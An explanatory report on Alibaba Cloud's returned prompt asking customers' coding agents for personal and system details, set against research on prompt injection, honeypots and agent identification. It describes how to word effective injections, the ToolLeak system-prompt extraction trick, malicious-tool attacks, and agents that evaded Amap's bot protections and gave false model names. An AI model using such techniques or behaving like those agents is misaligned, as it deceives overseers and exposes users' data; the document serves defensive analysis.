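
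In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and hid it in its final reply. Success rates are higher without the second condition, but models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 still carried out the harmful action in only 1% to 3% of attempts.

Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.0% of the time in the competition and 95.8% of the time in Fu and colleagues' research harness, so the gap can't come from the model alone. The competition figure is an average over all attempts by hundreds of people, including first drafts and bad ideas. Fu and colleagues used carefully prepared messages and delivered them in the most effective place. The competition's scenarios also asked for actions that were clearly against the user's interests, whereas a request for the agent's name and IP address is easier to mistake for routine diagnostics.

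The returned prompt was placed and largely worded like the messages Fu and colleagues used. Their figures are probably the better guide to how agents of that generation would have behaved, though they come from one toy application. The competition results suggest that more robust models might have complied far less often.

### Fixed texts and attackers who adapt

Many older tests, including the 2024 benchmark AgentDojo, mostly use attack texts prepared in advance. A model can do well on such a test because it learned during training to recognise that style of attack, but a real attacker who fails can try something else.

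The Chinese technology outlet 科技行者 reports in *当AI助手被人下药，它该怎么"清醒"过来* (2026; roughly, "When someone drugs an AI assistant, how does it sober up?") that Meta-SecAlign, a method of training models to resist injections, cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 99.4% to 28.9%. Researchers then used PISmith, which trains a second model to attack the first and rewards it for finding texts that work. These attacks succeeded against the protected model 94.0% of the time, almost as often as against the unprotected one (97.9%).

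An average success rate also doesn't account for attackers reusing a text that works. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who tries 200 different texts can expect about one to work. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. They also reran 44 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, with success rates between 44% and 81%.

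The reports describe only one text from Alibaba Cloud, and nothing suggests that the company tuned it against particular agents. But it was in a good position to do so, because its servers received the agents' requests and it could change its replies at any time. Fu and colleagues demonstrated how replies can be adapted with a server that chose each message based on what the agent had already done. The messages asked first for the machine's network identity, then for details of the internal network, and finally for credentials. All three models they tested completed every stage in all 15 runs.

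Repetition could also have raised the risk without any tuning. An agent that ignored the returned prompt might have made another query and received another copy. If the chance of compliance at each reading is *p* and the readings are independent, the chance of complying at least once in *n* readings is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.5% and 60 queries, this is about 26%. The readings would not be independent, because a model that has refused a text once will usually refuse it again, especially with its earlier refusal still in its context. The true figure for such an agent would lie between 0.5% and 26%.

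### What favoured compliance and what favoured refusal

The returned prompt came from a trusted sender. It also put pressure on the agent, because it took the place of the list of servers the user wanted and seemed to offer a way to get that list. An agent that stopped there would have had to report failure, and developers generally train coding agents to work around errors.

The request also looked like a procedure. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a study of fraud against coding agents, sets out three principles for writing injections of this kind. The instruction should appear to be the next step of the current task. It should call for something the agent can normally do, such as sending an email, and present that optional action as required. It should also rest on claims that the agent can't check from where it is. In one example, an agent is settling a travel expense that the company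 has already approved, and a web page falsely claims that the agent must also send a confirmation letter to the travel agency.

Alibaba Cloud's text used the word "requires", and an agent on the developer's Mac could not have checked whether the "analysis proxy" existed. The text fits the principle about the next step less well, because the queries needed none of the data, and an agent that compared the request with its task had a good reason to refuse. Yet agents in the tests by Fu and colleagues often performed actions that their task didn't need either, so the irrelevance of a request is weak protection on its own.

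Bagmar and Saraf cite an experiment by Qu and colleagues in which strong defences stopped every attack that gave the agent an explicit instruction. When the researchers hid the same payload in documentation that the agent reused, it got through in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases.

An unfamiliar destination should also have made an agent suspicious, but the package tests suggest that agents are poor judges of where data or software comes from. If the address was on an Alibaba domain, an agent would have had even less reason to suspect it. Asking for so many personal and technical details at once may also have made the request look strange.

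Agents were probably most likely to refuse the request for their operating instructions. AI companies train their models to keep these private. 新智元's *Claude Code被轻易攻破，仅需一个假工具* (roughly "Claude Code easily breached with just one fake tool", 2026) reports that models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuse nearly all plain requests for them. The article covers research from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Fudan University, published as *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025).

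The researchers got around these refusals with a method they call ToolLeak. They gave a coding agent an extra tool with an input field called "note" and described the field's contents as "system prompt". When the agent used the tool, the model filled in the field as it would any other, by copying out its operating instructions. In 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model, ToolLeak recovered the instructions more completely than any other method they tried. Its results scored between 0.891 and 0.958 for similarity in meaning to the reference instructions, while none of nine older methods reached 0.70.

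The same researchers also had a malicious tool report that setup was incomplete and that the agent had to run one more command. The attack worked on the older versions of all six products they tested, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. The returned prompt similarly described an unfinished procedure, and its "payload" of several named items is also a kind of form. However, Alibaba Cloud did not give the agent a tool with input fields. The agent would have had to write its own command to send the data, which would have given it another chance to notice the problem.

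Some agents reveal their instructions in ordinary conversation. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering what appeared to be the operating instructions of four agents within Claude Code, using a single question for each. Repeated extractions agreed closely, so the agents probably didn't invent the instructions, though some of the wording may be wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 revealed its instructions only on the fifth attempt. Before that, it had described "compliance framing" as a manipulation technique, and a demand for "attestation" is a good example of such framing.

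If an agent had complied, it therefore seems most likely that it would have answered only in part. It might have given its name, its model and the IP address, described its task in a sentence, and omitted or summarised its operating instructions.

### Where defences would have stopped the request

In June 2025 Willison described three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent, and called them the "lethal trifecta". The agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. Removing any one condition prevents the theft. A coding agent on a developer's own machine normally meets all three.

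Two of these conditions were harder to remove in the Alibaba Cloud case. Most customers would not have thought of their cloud provider's answers as untrusted content. An agent that manages cloud servers must also be able to contact the provider, and here the provider was the party asking for the data, so blocking connections to unknown parties would not necessarily have been enough.

**Ranking instructions by source.** A model trained to give tool output less authority than the user's request might have read the returned prompt and reported it without collecting any data. In research described by 科技行者, one such training method reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks to 61.2% but lowered the model's average score on ordinary tasks from 88.1% to 83.1%.

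A newer method, SecOPD, reduced attack success to 9.0% with no loss in the average score. It has the model answer a request that contains an injection, then checks how likely the original model would have been to produce each token of that answer without the injection. It discourages the tokens that appear only because of the injection. Applied to the developer's query, this would discourage a model from printing a Git email address that had nothing to do with his servers. The method assumes that untrusted text has already been identified. A harness can label all tool output as untrusted, but the model must still use the legitimate advice in error messages.

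**Warnings in the operating instructions** cost less than training, and a user can add them without the AI company's help. When Fu and colleagues added a general warning that tool output might contain unsafe instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still followed such instructions in 94.7% of runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 66.0%. A detailed policy that restricted access to system information, outgoing data and other sensitive actions cut those rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. Such a policy covers most of what Alibaba Cloud asked for, so it would probably have stopped an agent from complying.

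But the same policy made the agents refuse legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 60.7% of harmless tasks that needed similar actions. GPT-5.4-mini completed only 20.7%, and few developers would keep using an agent that failed so often.

With approvals on, the developer would have seen each command before it ran. A command that prints the Git email address looks harmless, and a busy developer might well have approved it. The command that sent the data would have been easier to spot because it would have contained the destination and possibly the data itself. A developer who read the commands would have stopped the request then, if not earlier. Many people switch approvals off because of the constant interruptions. Bagmar and Saraf ran Codex, Copilot and Cursor with settings that let commands run without approval.

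**Restricting file access** would have protected little of this information. Git usually keeps the user's email address in a settings file in the home folder, so an agent that could read only the project folder would have had trouble finding it. But the address of the code repository is normally stored inside the project folder. The task and the operating instructions are already in the model's input, and the login name often is too, because the harness includes the path of the current folder, which on a Mac usually contains the name. Environment variables are not files, so the harness has to remove them separately. A sandbox that only stops the agent from *changing* files would not have protected any of this information.

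**Restricted outgoing connections.** Limiting the agent to a list of permitted internet addresses would have been much more effective. The agent could still have collected the details, but it couldn't have sent them to an unlisted address. It would also have had trouble finding the Mac's public IP address, which usually requires a query to an outside website. But if the address in the returned prompt was on the same Alibaba domain as the API, a list that allowed the customer's own queries would also have let the details through. Restrictions also interfere with ordinary work, such as reading documentation or installing packages from new sites.

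**Permission checks on each action** can be more precise than a list of addresses. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness that keeps a set of permissions for each session and rejects any action outside them before it runs. According to the paper, permission to run any shell command is too broad, because shell commands can read secrets and contact the network. Permitting a few read-only queries through the `aliyun` tool would have been enough for the developer's task. The model might still have obeyed the returned prompt, but the harness would have rejected its attempts to read the Git settings or contact the address. However, someone has to choose these permissions beforehand, when a developer often doesn't know what a job will need.

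**Separating data from control.** Designs such as CaMeL, which Fu and colleagues list among the existing defences, go further and keep untrusted text out of the decision about what to do next. One model writes a complete plan from the user's request before it sees any outside data. Ordinary code then carries out the plan, and a second model without tools extracts information from the responses. For the developer's query, the plan would have been to request the servers in each region and print their names. The code would have found no list of servers in the returned prompt and reported an error. The instructions in that prompt could not have added a step to the plan. This design suits listing servers because the agent can plan the whole job in advance. It is much less suited to repairing a broken program, where each error message helps determine what to try next.

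## Who else has tried to identify AI agents or their users covertly?

Security researchers have used prompt injection against attacking agents since 2024. In October 2026, a research group hid text in a web page to contact agents that were collecting data from one of Alibaba's services. Earlier that year, Anthropic had instead hidden marks in the text that Claude Code sends with each request, in order to identify users connected with China. Alibaba Cloud's returned prompt has something in common with each of these cases, but Alibaba Cloud asked its own customers for far more.

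### Decoys for attacking agents

A honeypot is a decoy computer or service that exists only to attract attackers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, used to look for AI agents among the hacking programs that constantly probe machines on the internet. The honeypot contained prompt injections, and an agent that acted on one revealed that it used a language model. Over about three months, the honeypot recorded roughly 8.1 million hacking attempts and only eight possible AI agents, though it could have missed agents that ignored the injections.

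*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) went further with Mantis, a system that sets up decoy services and hides instructions to the attacker's AI agent in their responses. In one mode, the "tarpit", Mantis keeps the agent busy with pointless work. In another, it gets the agent to give the defender access to the attacker's machine. In tests using a decoy file server against attacks driven by Claude 3.5 Haiku, this counterattack worked in 9 of 10 runs on each of three practice targets, and none of the 30 attacks reached its goal. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (2025) proposed more defences that exploit the weaknesses of language models.

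By November 2026, Pasquini and Reworr, two of the researchers behind these early systems, preferred other methods. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), they and their colleagues describe injection as generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. They add that it immediately reveals to the agent that its surroundings are hostile, which ruins the whole honeypot. They also regard methods that take over the attacker's machine as a form of "hack-back", so defenders can't use them everywhere.

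Attackers can also learn to spot decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite tests of an attacking agent called Rouxii, which identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the typical signs, and in 19% without the list.

Several newer systems therefore deceive the agent without giving it orders. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during an attack, based on what the agent has done so far, and AgentTrap returns fake responses that build on one another. Both try to keep the attacker away from the real target, and neither identifies the model or harness. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes honeypots that lure autonomous attackers into an isolated "shadow".

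### A login step that asks for the model's name

The purpose of *Say Shibboleth* was to identify the model and harness behind an attack from only the requests that reached the target. One of the researchers' traps posed as a server offering access keys and database passwords for electrical substations. It used MCP, a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools.

An agent that tried to connect without naming its model received an error message stating that the connection required the model's name, in the exact form used by the company that serves it. MCP has no such requirement, but the message looked like an ordinary error about a missing parameter, and agents usually supplied the name. Alibaba Cloud's line about what its "analysis proxy" required had much the same form.

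Pasquini and colleagues don't count their error message as prompt injection, because it adds no separate command and changes the agent's task as little as possible, but they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. The returned prompt does seem to count as prompt injection, since it sent the agent to search environment variables and configuration files for details that the agent's queries didn't need.

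The agents often misnamed themselves, perhaps deliberately. The researchers ran 15 models against three traps. The agent gave its true name at some point in 89% of runs, but gave at least one false name in 32%. Fewer than half of all declarations named the model that was running. Many of the false names belonged to retired models. On the MCP trap, 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. In one run, Grok 4.6 sent 123 connection requests under 69 different names, and only one of them was correct.

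The researchers still identified the right model from these answers in 89% of runs. They listed the names that agents commonly borrow, rejected those, and took the first plausible name that remained. Believing the first name an agent gave was right in 76% of runs. These agents had instructions to attack something, so a customer's agent may be more truthful.

The trap also made the agent write a short justification of at least 80 characters before it could obtain the keys. Models phrase such texts differently, so the researchers compared short runs of letters in each text with samples from known models. Using both this comparison and the names the agents declared, they identified the correct model in 90% to 92% of runs on two traps. When they told six models to give a fake name, the declared names became much less useful, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

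The researchers used other tricks to identify harnesses. Some harnesses hide passwords in tool output before the model reads it, each in its own way, so an agent that later tries to log in with a partly hidden password reveals which harness it uses. Harnesses also wait different lengths of time for a slow command, which a trap can measure by leaving a request unanswered and timing how long the agent's side takes to disconnect. Using fixed rules based on such signs, the researchers picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

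Pasquini and colleagues measure the value of each question by the average difference between the answers that two agent configurations give. The score is 0 if all configurations answer alike and 1 if their answers never overlap:

δ(g) = E[TV(g(A_c), g(A_c′))]

Here g is the question, A_c and A_c′ are agents with two different configurations, and TV is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. E is the average over all pairs of different configurations. A question about the agent's model can score well, but one about the Git email address would score close to zero because the address depends on the person, not the software. Several items on Alibaba Cloud's list were of little use for finding out what kind of agent was calling.

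Alibaba Cloud might not have needed to ask agents to identify themselves. The paper cites work by Lugoloobi and colleagues, who identified which of 14 models was behind a browsing agent from only the actions and timings that a website records. Another system, Trace, identified the right family of models in 98% of honeypot sessions from the commands that attacking agents ran. Trace only had to distinguish between seven models in a single scenario, so its accuracy would probably be lower with real attackers. Both methods are also covert, but neither requires the agent to collect anything from its user's computer.

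### The agents that queried Amap

Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) approached agents that were already at work, rather than setting a trap and waiting for an attacker. Their group, Swarmchasers, studies AI agents that act outside their intended limits. Their report, *We found a Chinese fleet*, covers agents on Tencent Cloud that tried to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between 28 September and 8 October 2026. The agents were trying to answer mundane questions, such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most Amap users chose as their destination. One of the few successful runs returned 71% for the north gate.

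Amap has protections against bots, and the agents tried many ways around them. In particular, they used urlquery.net, a public service that opens a suspicious web address in its own browser and publishes a report on what happened. The agents packed small programs into web addresses so that urlquery's browser would run them. They also tried Amap keys that other people had leaked in public code, and probed Alibaba servers that were not meant for public use. The researchers discovered the agents' activity through the published scan reports, after noticing at a hackathon in early October that Amap had become the most frequently scanned site on urlquery.

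#### How the researchers questioned the agents

The group published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still running. A message in one of the online drop boxes where the agents left their results then suggested that agents had read the report. In response, the researchers added a passage to it that agents fetching the page would receive but human readers couldn't see. The passage advertised a service that would pass requests for web data to an agent able to operate a computer. The researchers and a Claude agent actually ran the service.

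钛媒体's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了*, a Chinese account of the affair, dates the hidden text to 7 October and reports that ten messages had arrived by the next morning. The agents apparently came to the service because it offered help with a task they had been failing at. The substation keys in *Say Shibboleth* worked similarly.

Eicher and colleagues print an exchange in which they first asked an agent which model it was. It replied only that it was an automated research agent checking a public fact about a map. They then answered its question about Amap and asked, "if you are willing", for the output of two commands that describe a computer's operating system and running programs. They told it to remove keys, tokens and passwords first. The agent thanked them and said it was in a restricted Tencent sandbox with no direct internet connection. It declined, for security reasons, to give details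 of its processes or network settings.

钛媒体 reports that the agents usually refused when the researchers asked them to run particular commands, and said more when the researchers wrote in Chinese and offered help. This lends some real-world support to the guess that an agent would have answered Alibaba Cloud's request only in part. But the sample was small, the models were unidentified, and the researchers' tone was much friendlier than the returned prompt's.

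The method has weaknesses. The agents had found the service by reading the researchers' page, so if that page already named the Tencent sandbox, an agent could have been repeating what it had read. The researchers also misled the agents about who was running the service. By supplying Amap data, they seem to have helped at least one agent get data that Amap's protections were meant to withhold.

#### How many attempts

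Eicher and colleagues count more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), gives 2,818, and 钛媒体 gives 2,599 submissions to urlquery by the evening of 5 October. These small differences probably reflect different cut-off dates.

钛媒体 also reports at least 35,300 requests to Amap over the same period. Each submission to urlquery could contain a program that contacted Amap repeatedly, and there were about 14 requests per submission on average. Only 1,676 requests directly received a response marked as successful, and many of those responses were only CAPTCHAs. In a sample of 2,372 scan reports, 45% ended at an empty Amap page or a login screen and 24% at a blank page.

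#### How firm the attribution is

The evidence that the agents ran on Tencent's infrastructure is strong. According to FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026), every direct request from the agents' code carried a label from an intermediary server named "hysandbox-ats". Tencent obtained a certificate for `*.hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com` on 18 August. Tencent Cloud servers also created all 17 of the drop boxes that the researchers could examine by 5 October.

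Cloud providers rent servers to other people, so the location alone didn't prove that Tencent was operating the agents. The letters "HY" suggested a link with Hunyuan, Tencent's AI models, but this was weak evidence. Tencent largely settled the question on 16 October when it said, according to The Straits Times, that agents used to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. Tencent denied that the activity came from Hunyuan models and said it had found no deliberate targeting. It promised tighter network controls and better monitoring.

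It is still unknown which models the agents used. Many called themselves Claude, and about 19% of the labels they attached to their scans contained that name. Eicher and colleagues think these agents were probably mistaken. One innocent explanation, which 钛媒体 points out, is that the harness may have told a different model that it was Claude Code. FintecDaily instead describes the AI as lying about its identity. Any answers to Alibaba Cloud's question about the agent's model would have been similarly unreliable.

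Alibaba was the target in the Amap affair, less than two months before the December incident. It declined to comment on the affair, and nothing published connects the affair with the returned prompt. But the affair shows that Alibaba had good reason to worry about automated callers that conceal what they are.

### Hidden markers in Claude Code

Anthropic had a related problem with people reselling access to its models, and it built a covert check into Claude Code. IT Home's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026) (roughly "Anthropic responds over hidden Claude Code code that detects Chinese users") reports that a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, revealed the check on 30 June 2026. It had been there since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April. The release notes never mentioned it, and the code was lightly scrambled to make it harder to read.

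*偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026) credits the discovery to a developer called Thereallo instead. Either way, other people could check the finding. *实锤了：Claude Code偷查用户，时区、中国AI实验室全是关键词* (机器之心, 2026) describes a published code review that found the mechanism in three versions of Claude Code.

#### How the markers worked

Claude Code normally sends its requests straight to Anthropic, but a user can set a different address, for example to go through a company gateway or a reseller. When a user had done this, the program checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone (Shanghai or Urumqi). It also compared the address with a list of 147 entries, which included the domains of Baidu, Alibaba, ByteDance and Chinese AI laboratories, and many services that resell access to Claude.

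The program recorded the results in the operating instructions sent to the model with every request, which contain a line such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30". On a computer in a Chinese time zone, it changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. It could also replace the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three others that look almost identical on a screen. One stood for a Chinese or listed domain that didn't belong to an AI laboratory, another for a link to a Chinese AI laboratory, and the third for both.

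Two date formats and four apostrophes, counting the ordinary one, gave eight possible combinations, or three bits of information, far less than Alibaba Cloud requested. But every request included the marks. A reseller that forwarded a customer's prompt to Anthropic would have hidden the customer's internet address, but would normally have forwarded the altered date line. This may be why Anthropic put the marks in the prompt.

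The markers were in text that a model reads, but they were not prompt injection because they gave the model no instruction. The check worked whether or not the model detected anything odd. The tool read the settings without an agent's help. The code was on users' own computers, but nobody reported it for almost three months.

#### Anthropic's explanation and the criticism

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the mechanism on X. Shihipar called it an experiment, begun in March, to prevent unauthorised resale of accounts and protect against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had already planned to remove the code. IT Home dates the version without the code to 2 July, while 屠 dates it to 1 July.

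The purpose is plausible, because the list included resellers and AI laboratories. But 屠 notes that Anthropic did not explain why it had never disclosed the check. Anthropic also did not say why the check needed users' time zones or why it hid the results in punctuation, according to 智东西's *中国用户被针对！Anthropic承认私藏“木马”Claude信任崩塌，网友直呼太可怕* (2026). A time zone is a crude sign of abuse, because a reseller in Shanghai shares it with an ordinary programmer there whose employer runs a gateway.

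The developer who exposed the mechanism called it "spyware". 智东西 reported in a headline that Anthropic had admitted to a "trojan", meaning harmful software disguised as something useful, but the company admitted only to an experiment against abuse. The published descriptions mention time zones and addresses but no theft of files or passwords, so "spyware" seems an exaggeration. Users still had good reason to object to a secret check on their computers.

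Within days, Alibaba classed Claude Code as high-risk software and banned it, as *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (Stan, 2026) reported on 3 July. China's industry ministry also issued a warning. Five months later, Alibaba's cloud business asked a customer's agent for far more information than Claude Code had recorded, including details of Claude Code's model configuration.

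### How the December case compares

| Case | Target | The company's own customers? | Information sought | Did the target know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Agents attacking a decoy | No | Whether an AI agent is present; in *Say Shibboleth*, its model and harness | No |
| Amap agents | Agents trying to get around Amap's protections | No | Model, task, environment and operator | The agents saw the questions but not who was asking |
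| Claude Code markers | Users with a custom address, sorted by time zone and domain | Yes, though some came through resellers | Time zone and type of address | No |
| Returned prompt | A customer's agent, on suspicion of automated abuse | Yes | Details of the user, computer, project, agent and task, including operating instructions | The agent received the request, but Alibaba Cloud did not ask the customer directly |

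Honeypots are the easiest of these to justify because a decoy has no customers, so even a visitor who is misclassified had no legitimate reason to be there. Alibaba Cloud put its questions into a live service that people pay for, so any mistake by its risk-control rules could affect a customer looking up their own servers.

The Amap researchers came closest to Alibaba Cloud's method, because they also used text meant for an agent to ask about its surroundings. But they presented their questions as optional and asked the agent to leave out secrets. Alibaba Cloud's prompt presented its questions as required, and neither published account of it mentions a similar precaution.

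The Claude Code case is a much closer parallel for how a company treats its users. Both companies gave abuse as the reason and announced within about a day of the exposure that they would stop. The reports don't mention any earlier notice to users in either case. Alibaba Cloud sought much more information, but its request was in plain English that a customer could find in the tool output, and it depended on an agent's cooperation. Claude Code's check ran automatically, and a user who had never heard of it could not refuse.

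## Could the request have separated abusers from ordinary customers?

A customer's agent and an intruder's agent can send a cloud provider identical requests. Alibaba Cloud said it wanted the details to recognise malicious callers more accurately. Whether the answers would have helped depends mostly on who would have sent them.

### What abuse looks like to a cloud provider

A program usually proves its identity to Alibaba Cloud with an AccessKey, a pair of codes that works much like a username and password. The program signs each request with the secret half, and the server checks the signature. Anyone who copies both halves, perhaps from code that an employee published by mistake, can send requests that pass this check.

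Alibaba Cloud's *AccessKey leak response plan* warns that a leak can lead to unexpected charges, ransom demands and harm to other users. But an intruder first has to find out what the account contains. This search, called enumeration, consists largely of ordinary read-only queries about servers, databases and permissions, and it can be quick. In a November 2025 attack on an Amazon Web Services account, the attacker went from first access to administrator rights in eight minutes (Brucato and Clark, 2026, *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*).

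Some abuse involves no theft. A customer whose script is stuck in a loop can overload a gateway and slow the service for everyone who shares it.

Alibaba Cloud's *AccessKey Threat Detection and Leak Response Plan* tells customers to watch for a key being used outside normal hours, from an unexpected internet address, or to go through whole lists of resources. The other plan also lists large numbers of requests in a short period. An agent doing legitimate work can show all of these signs. It goes through lists quickly, its user may leave it running overnight, and its address won't match the office's if it runs on a rented server.

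Alibaba Cloud encourages some of this behaviour. Its introduction to the `aliyun` tool recommends "cross-region inspection" and includes a script that lists a customer's servers in Hangzhou, Shanghai and Beijing. An Alibaba Cloud skill on skills.sh, for checking a customer's network exposure, takes an agent through at least nine steps and tells it to continue with the others if one of the later steps fails. A client that keeps querying despite refusals looks much like someone testing what a stolen key gives access to.

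Security companies have the same difficulty. Elastic's rule for detecting bursts of such queries on Amazon's cloud, *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource*, is rated "low" severity and lists administrators and automated systems as likely sources of false alarms. On employees' computers, Intezer (2026) found that coding agents read stored credentials and open network tunnels as part of legitimate work, which a detection engine can't distinguish from the early stages of an intrusion. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch disguised commands in PowerShell, a Windows command language. The company says AI agents now set off the rule by writing commands with similar formatting.

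### The case for asking the agent

Traffic data record what a client did. An agent's context window also contains the user's request, which often gives the reason for those actions. Suppose two agents each list every database in an account, one to prepare a backup report and the other to find customer records worth copying. Their traffic may look the same until the copying starts. If the agents described their tasks truthfully, the provider could tell them apart in time to prevent the copying.

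Alibaba Cloud could also have compared the answers with what it knew about the account. If a bakery owns the account but the Git email address belongs to someone at an unrelated company, an intruder may be using the bakery's key. But a freelancer working for the bakery would produce the same mismatch, so it would justify investigating further but not blocking anyone.

Asking takes little effort, and the customer doesn't have to install anything. An intruder who leaves an agent unsupervised might not notice that it has answered. Even false answers can be of some use, since Pasquini and colleagues could often identify the model behind an attack from the false names it gave.

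### The case against

An abuser can easily evade this method. It misses any abuse that doesn't use an agent, because a conventional script can't answer the questions. An abuser who does use an agent can tell it in advance to ignore such requests, or to reply that it is preparing a routine inventory for the finance department. Changing the User-Agent string would also have worked, because a small change made the prompt disappear in the developer's tests.

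A method like this mostly catches people who don't know about it, and anyone planning abuse could prepare for it once the developer had posted the text on a public forum.

Truthful answers can also mislead. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that honest agents, agents run by attackers and hijacked agents now produce the same kinds of actions on a computer. A hijacked agent belongs to an honest user but follows an outsider's instructions. If it were asked about its task and gave the user's original request, the provider would see a harmless job and a real customer's name.

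### An example with invented rates

Suppose Alibaba Cloud's rules flag 10,000 sessions as suspicious, of which 200 are abusive and 9,800 belong to ordinary customers. These numbers, and the reply rates in the table, are invented. The last column shows the probability that a reply came from an abuser.

| Ordinary agents that reply | Abusive agents that reply | Ordinary replies | Abusive replies | Abusive share of replies |
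|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 490 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 490 | 100 | 17% |
| 60% | 100% | 5,880 | 200 | 3% |

Of the flagged sessions, 2% are abusive. In the first row, 490 of 492 replies come from ordinary customers, so a reply is evidence that the sender is honest. In the second row, 100 of 590 replies come from abusers, so a session with a reply is about eight times as likely to be abusive as flagged sessions overall. Even so, a provider that treated everyone who replied as an abuser would be wrong about five times out of six, and it would hold the private details of 490 ordinary customers.

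The general rule is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds of abuse after a reply = odds before × (*r*ₐ / *r*ₒ)

Here *r*ₐ is the share of abusive agents that reply and *r*ₒ is the share of ordinary agents that reply. Before any reply, the odds that an agent is abusive are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. If both groups reply equally often, the ratio *r*ₐ/*r*ₒ is 1 and a reply is no evidence of abuse. For most replies to come from abusers, abusive agents would have to reply more than 49 times as often as ordinary ones. That is impossible if 5% of ordinary agents reply, because 49 times 5% is 245%. Even if every abusive agent replied, the rate among ordinary agents would have to be below about 2%.

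The third row uses a rate closer to the experiments by Fu and colleagues, in which two commercial coding agents followed instructions in a server's error messages about 60% of the time. If ordinary customers' agents answered at that rate, the provider would collect details from 5,880 of them. Even if every abuser answered, a reply would hardly change the odds that the sender was an abuser.

Silence is no better as a test. In the first row, 198 of the 9,508 silent sessions are abusive, which is again about 2%.

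These figures understate how useful the method could be, because they count replies without considering their content. Suppose that in the second row, 30 of the abusive agents openly describe a harmful task, and 5 of the ordinary ones describe something that only sounds harmful, such as an authorised security test. The provider would then have 35 alarming replies, 30 of them from abusers, which would be useful. But this depends on abusers' agents answering candidly, and abusers who know about the question can easily prevent that.

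No published data show which group replies more often. Customers' agents have good reason to trust their cloud provider, and their users have no reason to warn them against it. But abusers may be more likely to switch off approvals or choose models with weaker safety training. The attacking agents in the honeypot tests usually supplied a model name when a server required one, but nobody tested ordinary agents the same way.

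### What the provider already knew

Alibaba Cloud could tell which account a request came from without an agent's help, because the signature identifies the key and therefore the account. For services connected to ActionTrail, the company's logging product, a customer can look up every call a key made in the past 90 days. According to Alibaba Cloud, the record includes the time, action, service and IP address.

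A signature can't show whether the person using the key has permission to use it. The account owner can usually answer that, and Alibaba Cloud has the owner's contact details. If the key was stolen, the owner also wants to answer truthfully, while the intruder benefits if the agent gives a false answer. If the abuser opened the account, asking the owner is pointless, but Alibaba Cloud can still limit or close the account without knowing the owner's Git email address.

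### Other ways to deal with suspicious calls

Alibaba Cloud already documents several alternatives, and other organisations are developing standards for identifying agents. These approaches differ in what they prove and how much information they collect.

| Measure | What it can establish | What the provider collects | How an abuser can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the agent | The client's own description of itself | Details of the person, computer, project and task | Silence, lies or a different User-Agent string |
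| Throttling (refusing calls above a set rate) | That the account has sent too many calls | A count of calls | Slower calls |
| Limits on each key | That a call is within the customer's own rules | Little or nothing new | Staying within those rules |
| Alert to the account owner | Whether the owner recognises the activity | The owner's answer | Acting before the owner does |
| New login | That someone can log in to the account now | A record of the login | Stealing or creating a login as well |
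| Cryptographic attestation | Which software is running | A signed statement about the software | Giving approved software a harmful task |
| Signed agent identity | That the holder of a published key signed the request | A web address and a signature | Not signing, or setting up a new identity |

#### Throttling

If the problem is too many calls, the provider can refuse the extra ones without asking who sent them or why. Alibaba Cloud's *Throttling and quota management* gives 200 calls per minute and 5 calls per second as examples of limits on a single operation. Customers can look up the limits and ask for higher ones. An agent that listed servers, databases and disks in 20 regions would make 20 calls to each operation. That is well within the per-minute limit, though the agent might exceed the per-second limit if it sent them all at once.

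Alibaba Cloud limits one set of monitoring queries to 50 calls per second. For requests over that limit, its *How do I resolve request failures caused by API throttling?* gives the error code `Throttling.User` and the message "Request was denied due to user flow control". Huawei Cloud, a competitor, includes the limit and the time window in its error, for example 10 calls in 1 second. An agent that reads Huawei Cloud's error can slow down and finish its job.

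Alibaba Cloud also says throttling can detect malicious calls and raise alerts. A rate limit can contain the damage from such calls, but it can't distinguish a thief from a busy customer, and a thief who makes calls slowly enough can stay below it. For its Elasticsearch search service, Alibaba Cloud counts calls by everyone in an account together, so one employee's agent can use up a colleague's allowance.

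#### Limits on each key

A customer can give an agent a key that permits only read-only queries. Someone who steals that key can still run those queries but can't delete a database. Alibaba Cloud has also been testing, by invitation, a way to restrict a key to certain internet addresses, which would make a stolen copy useless almost anywhere else.

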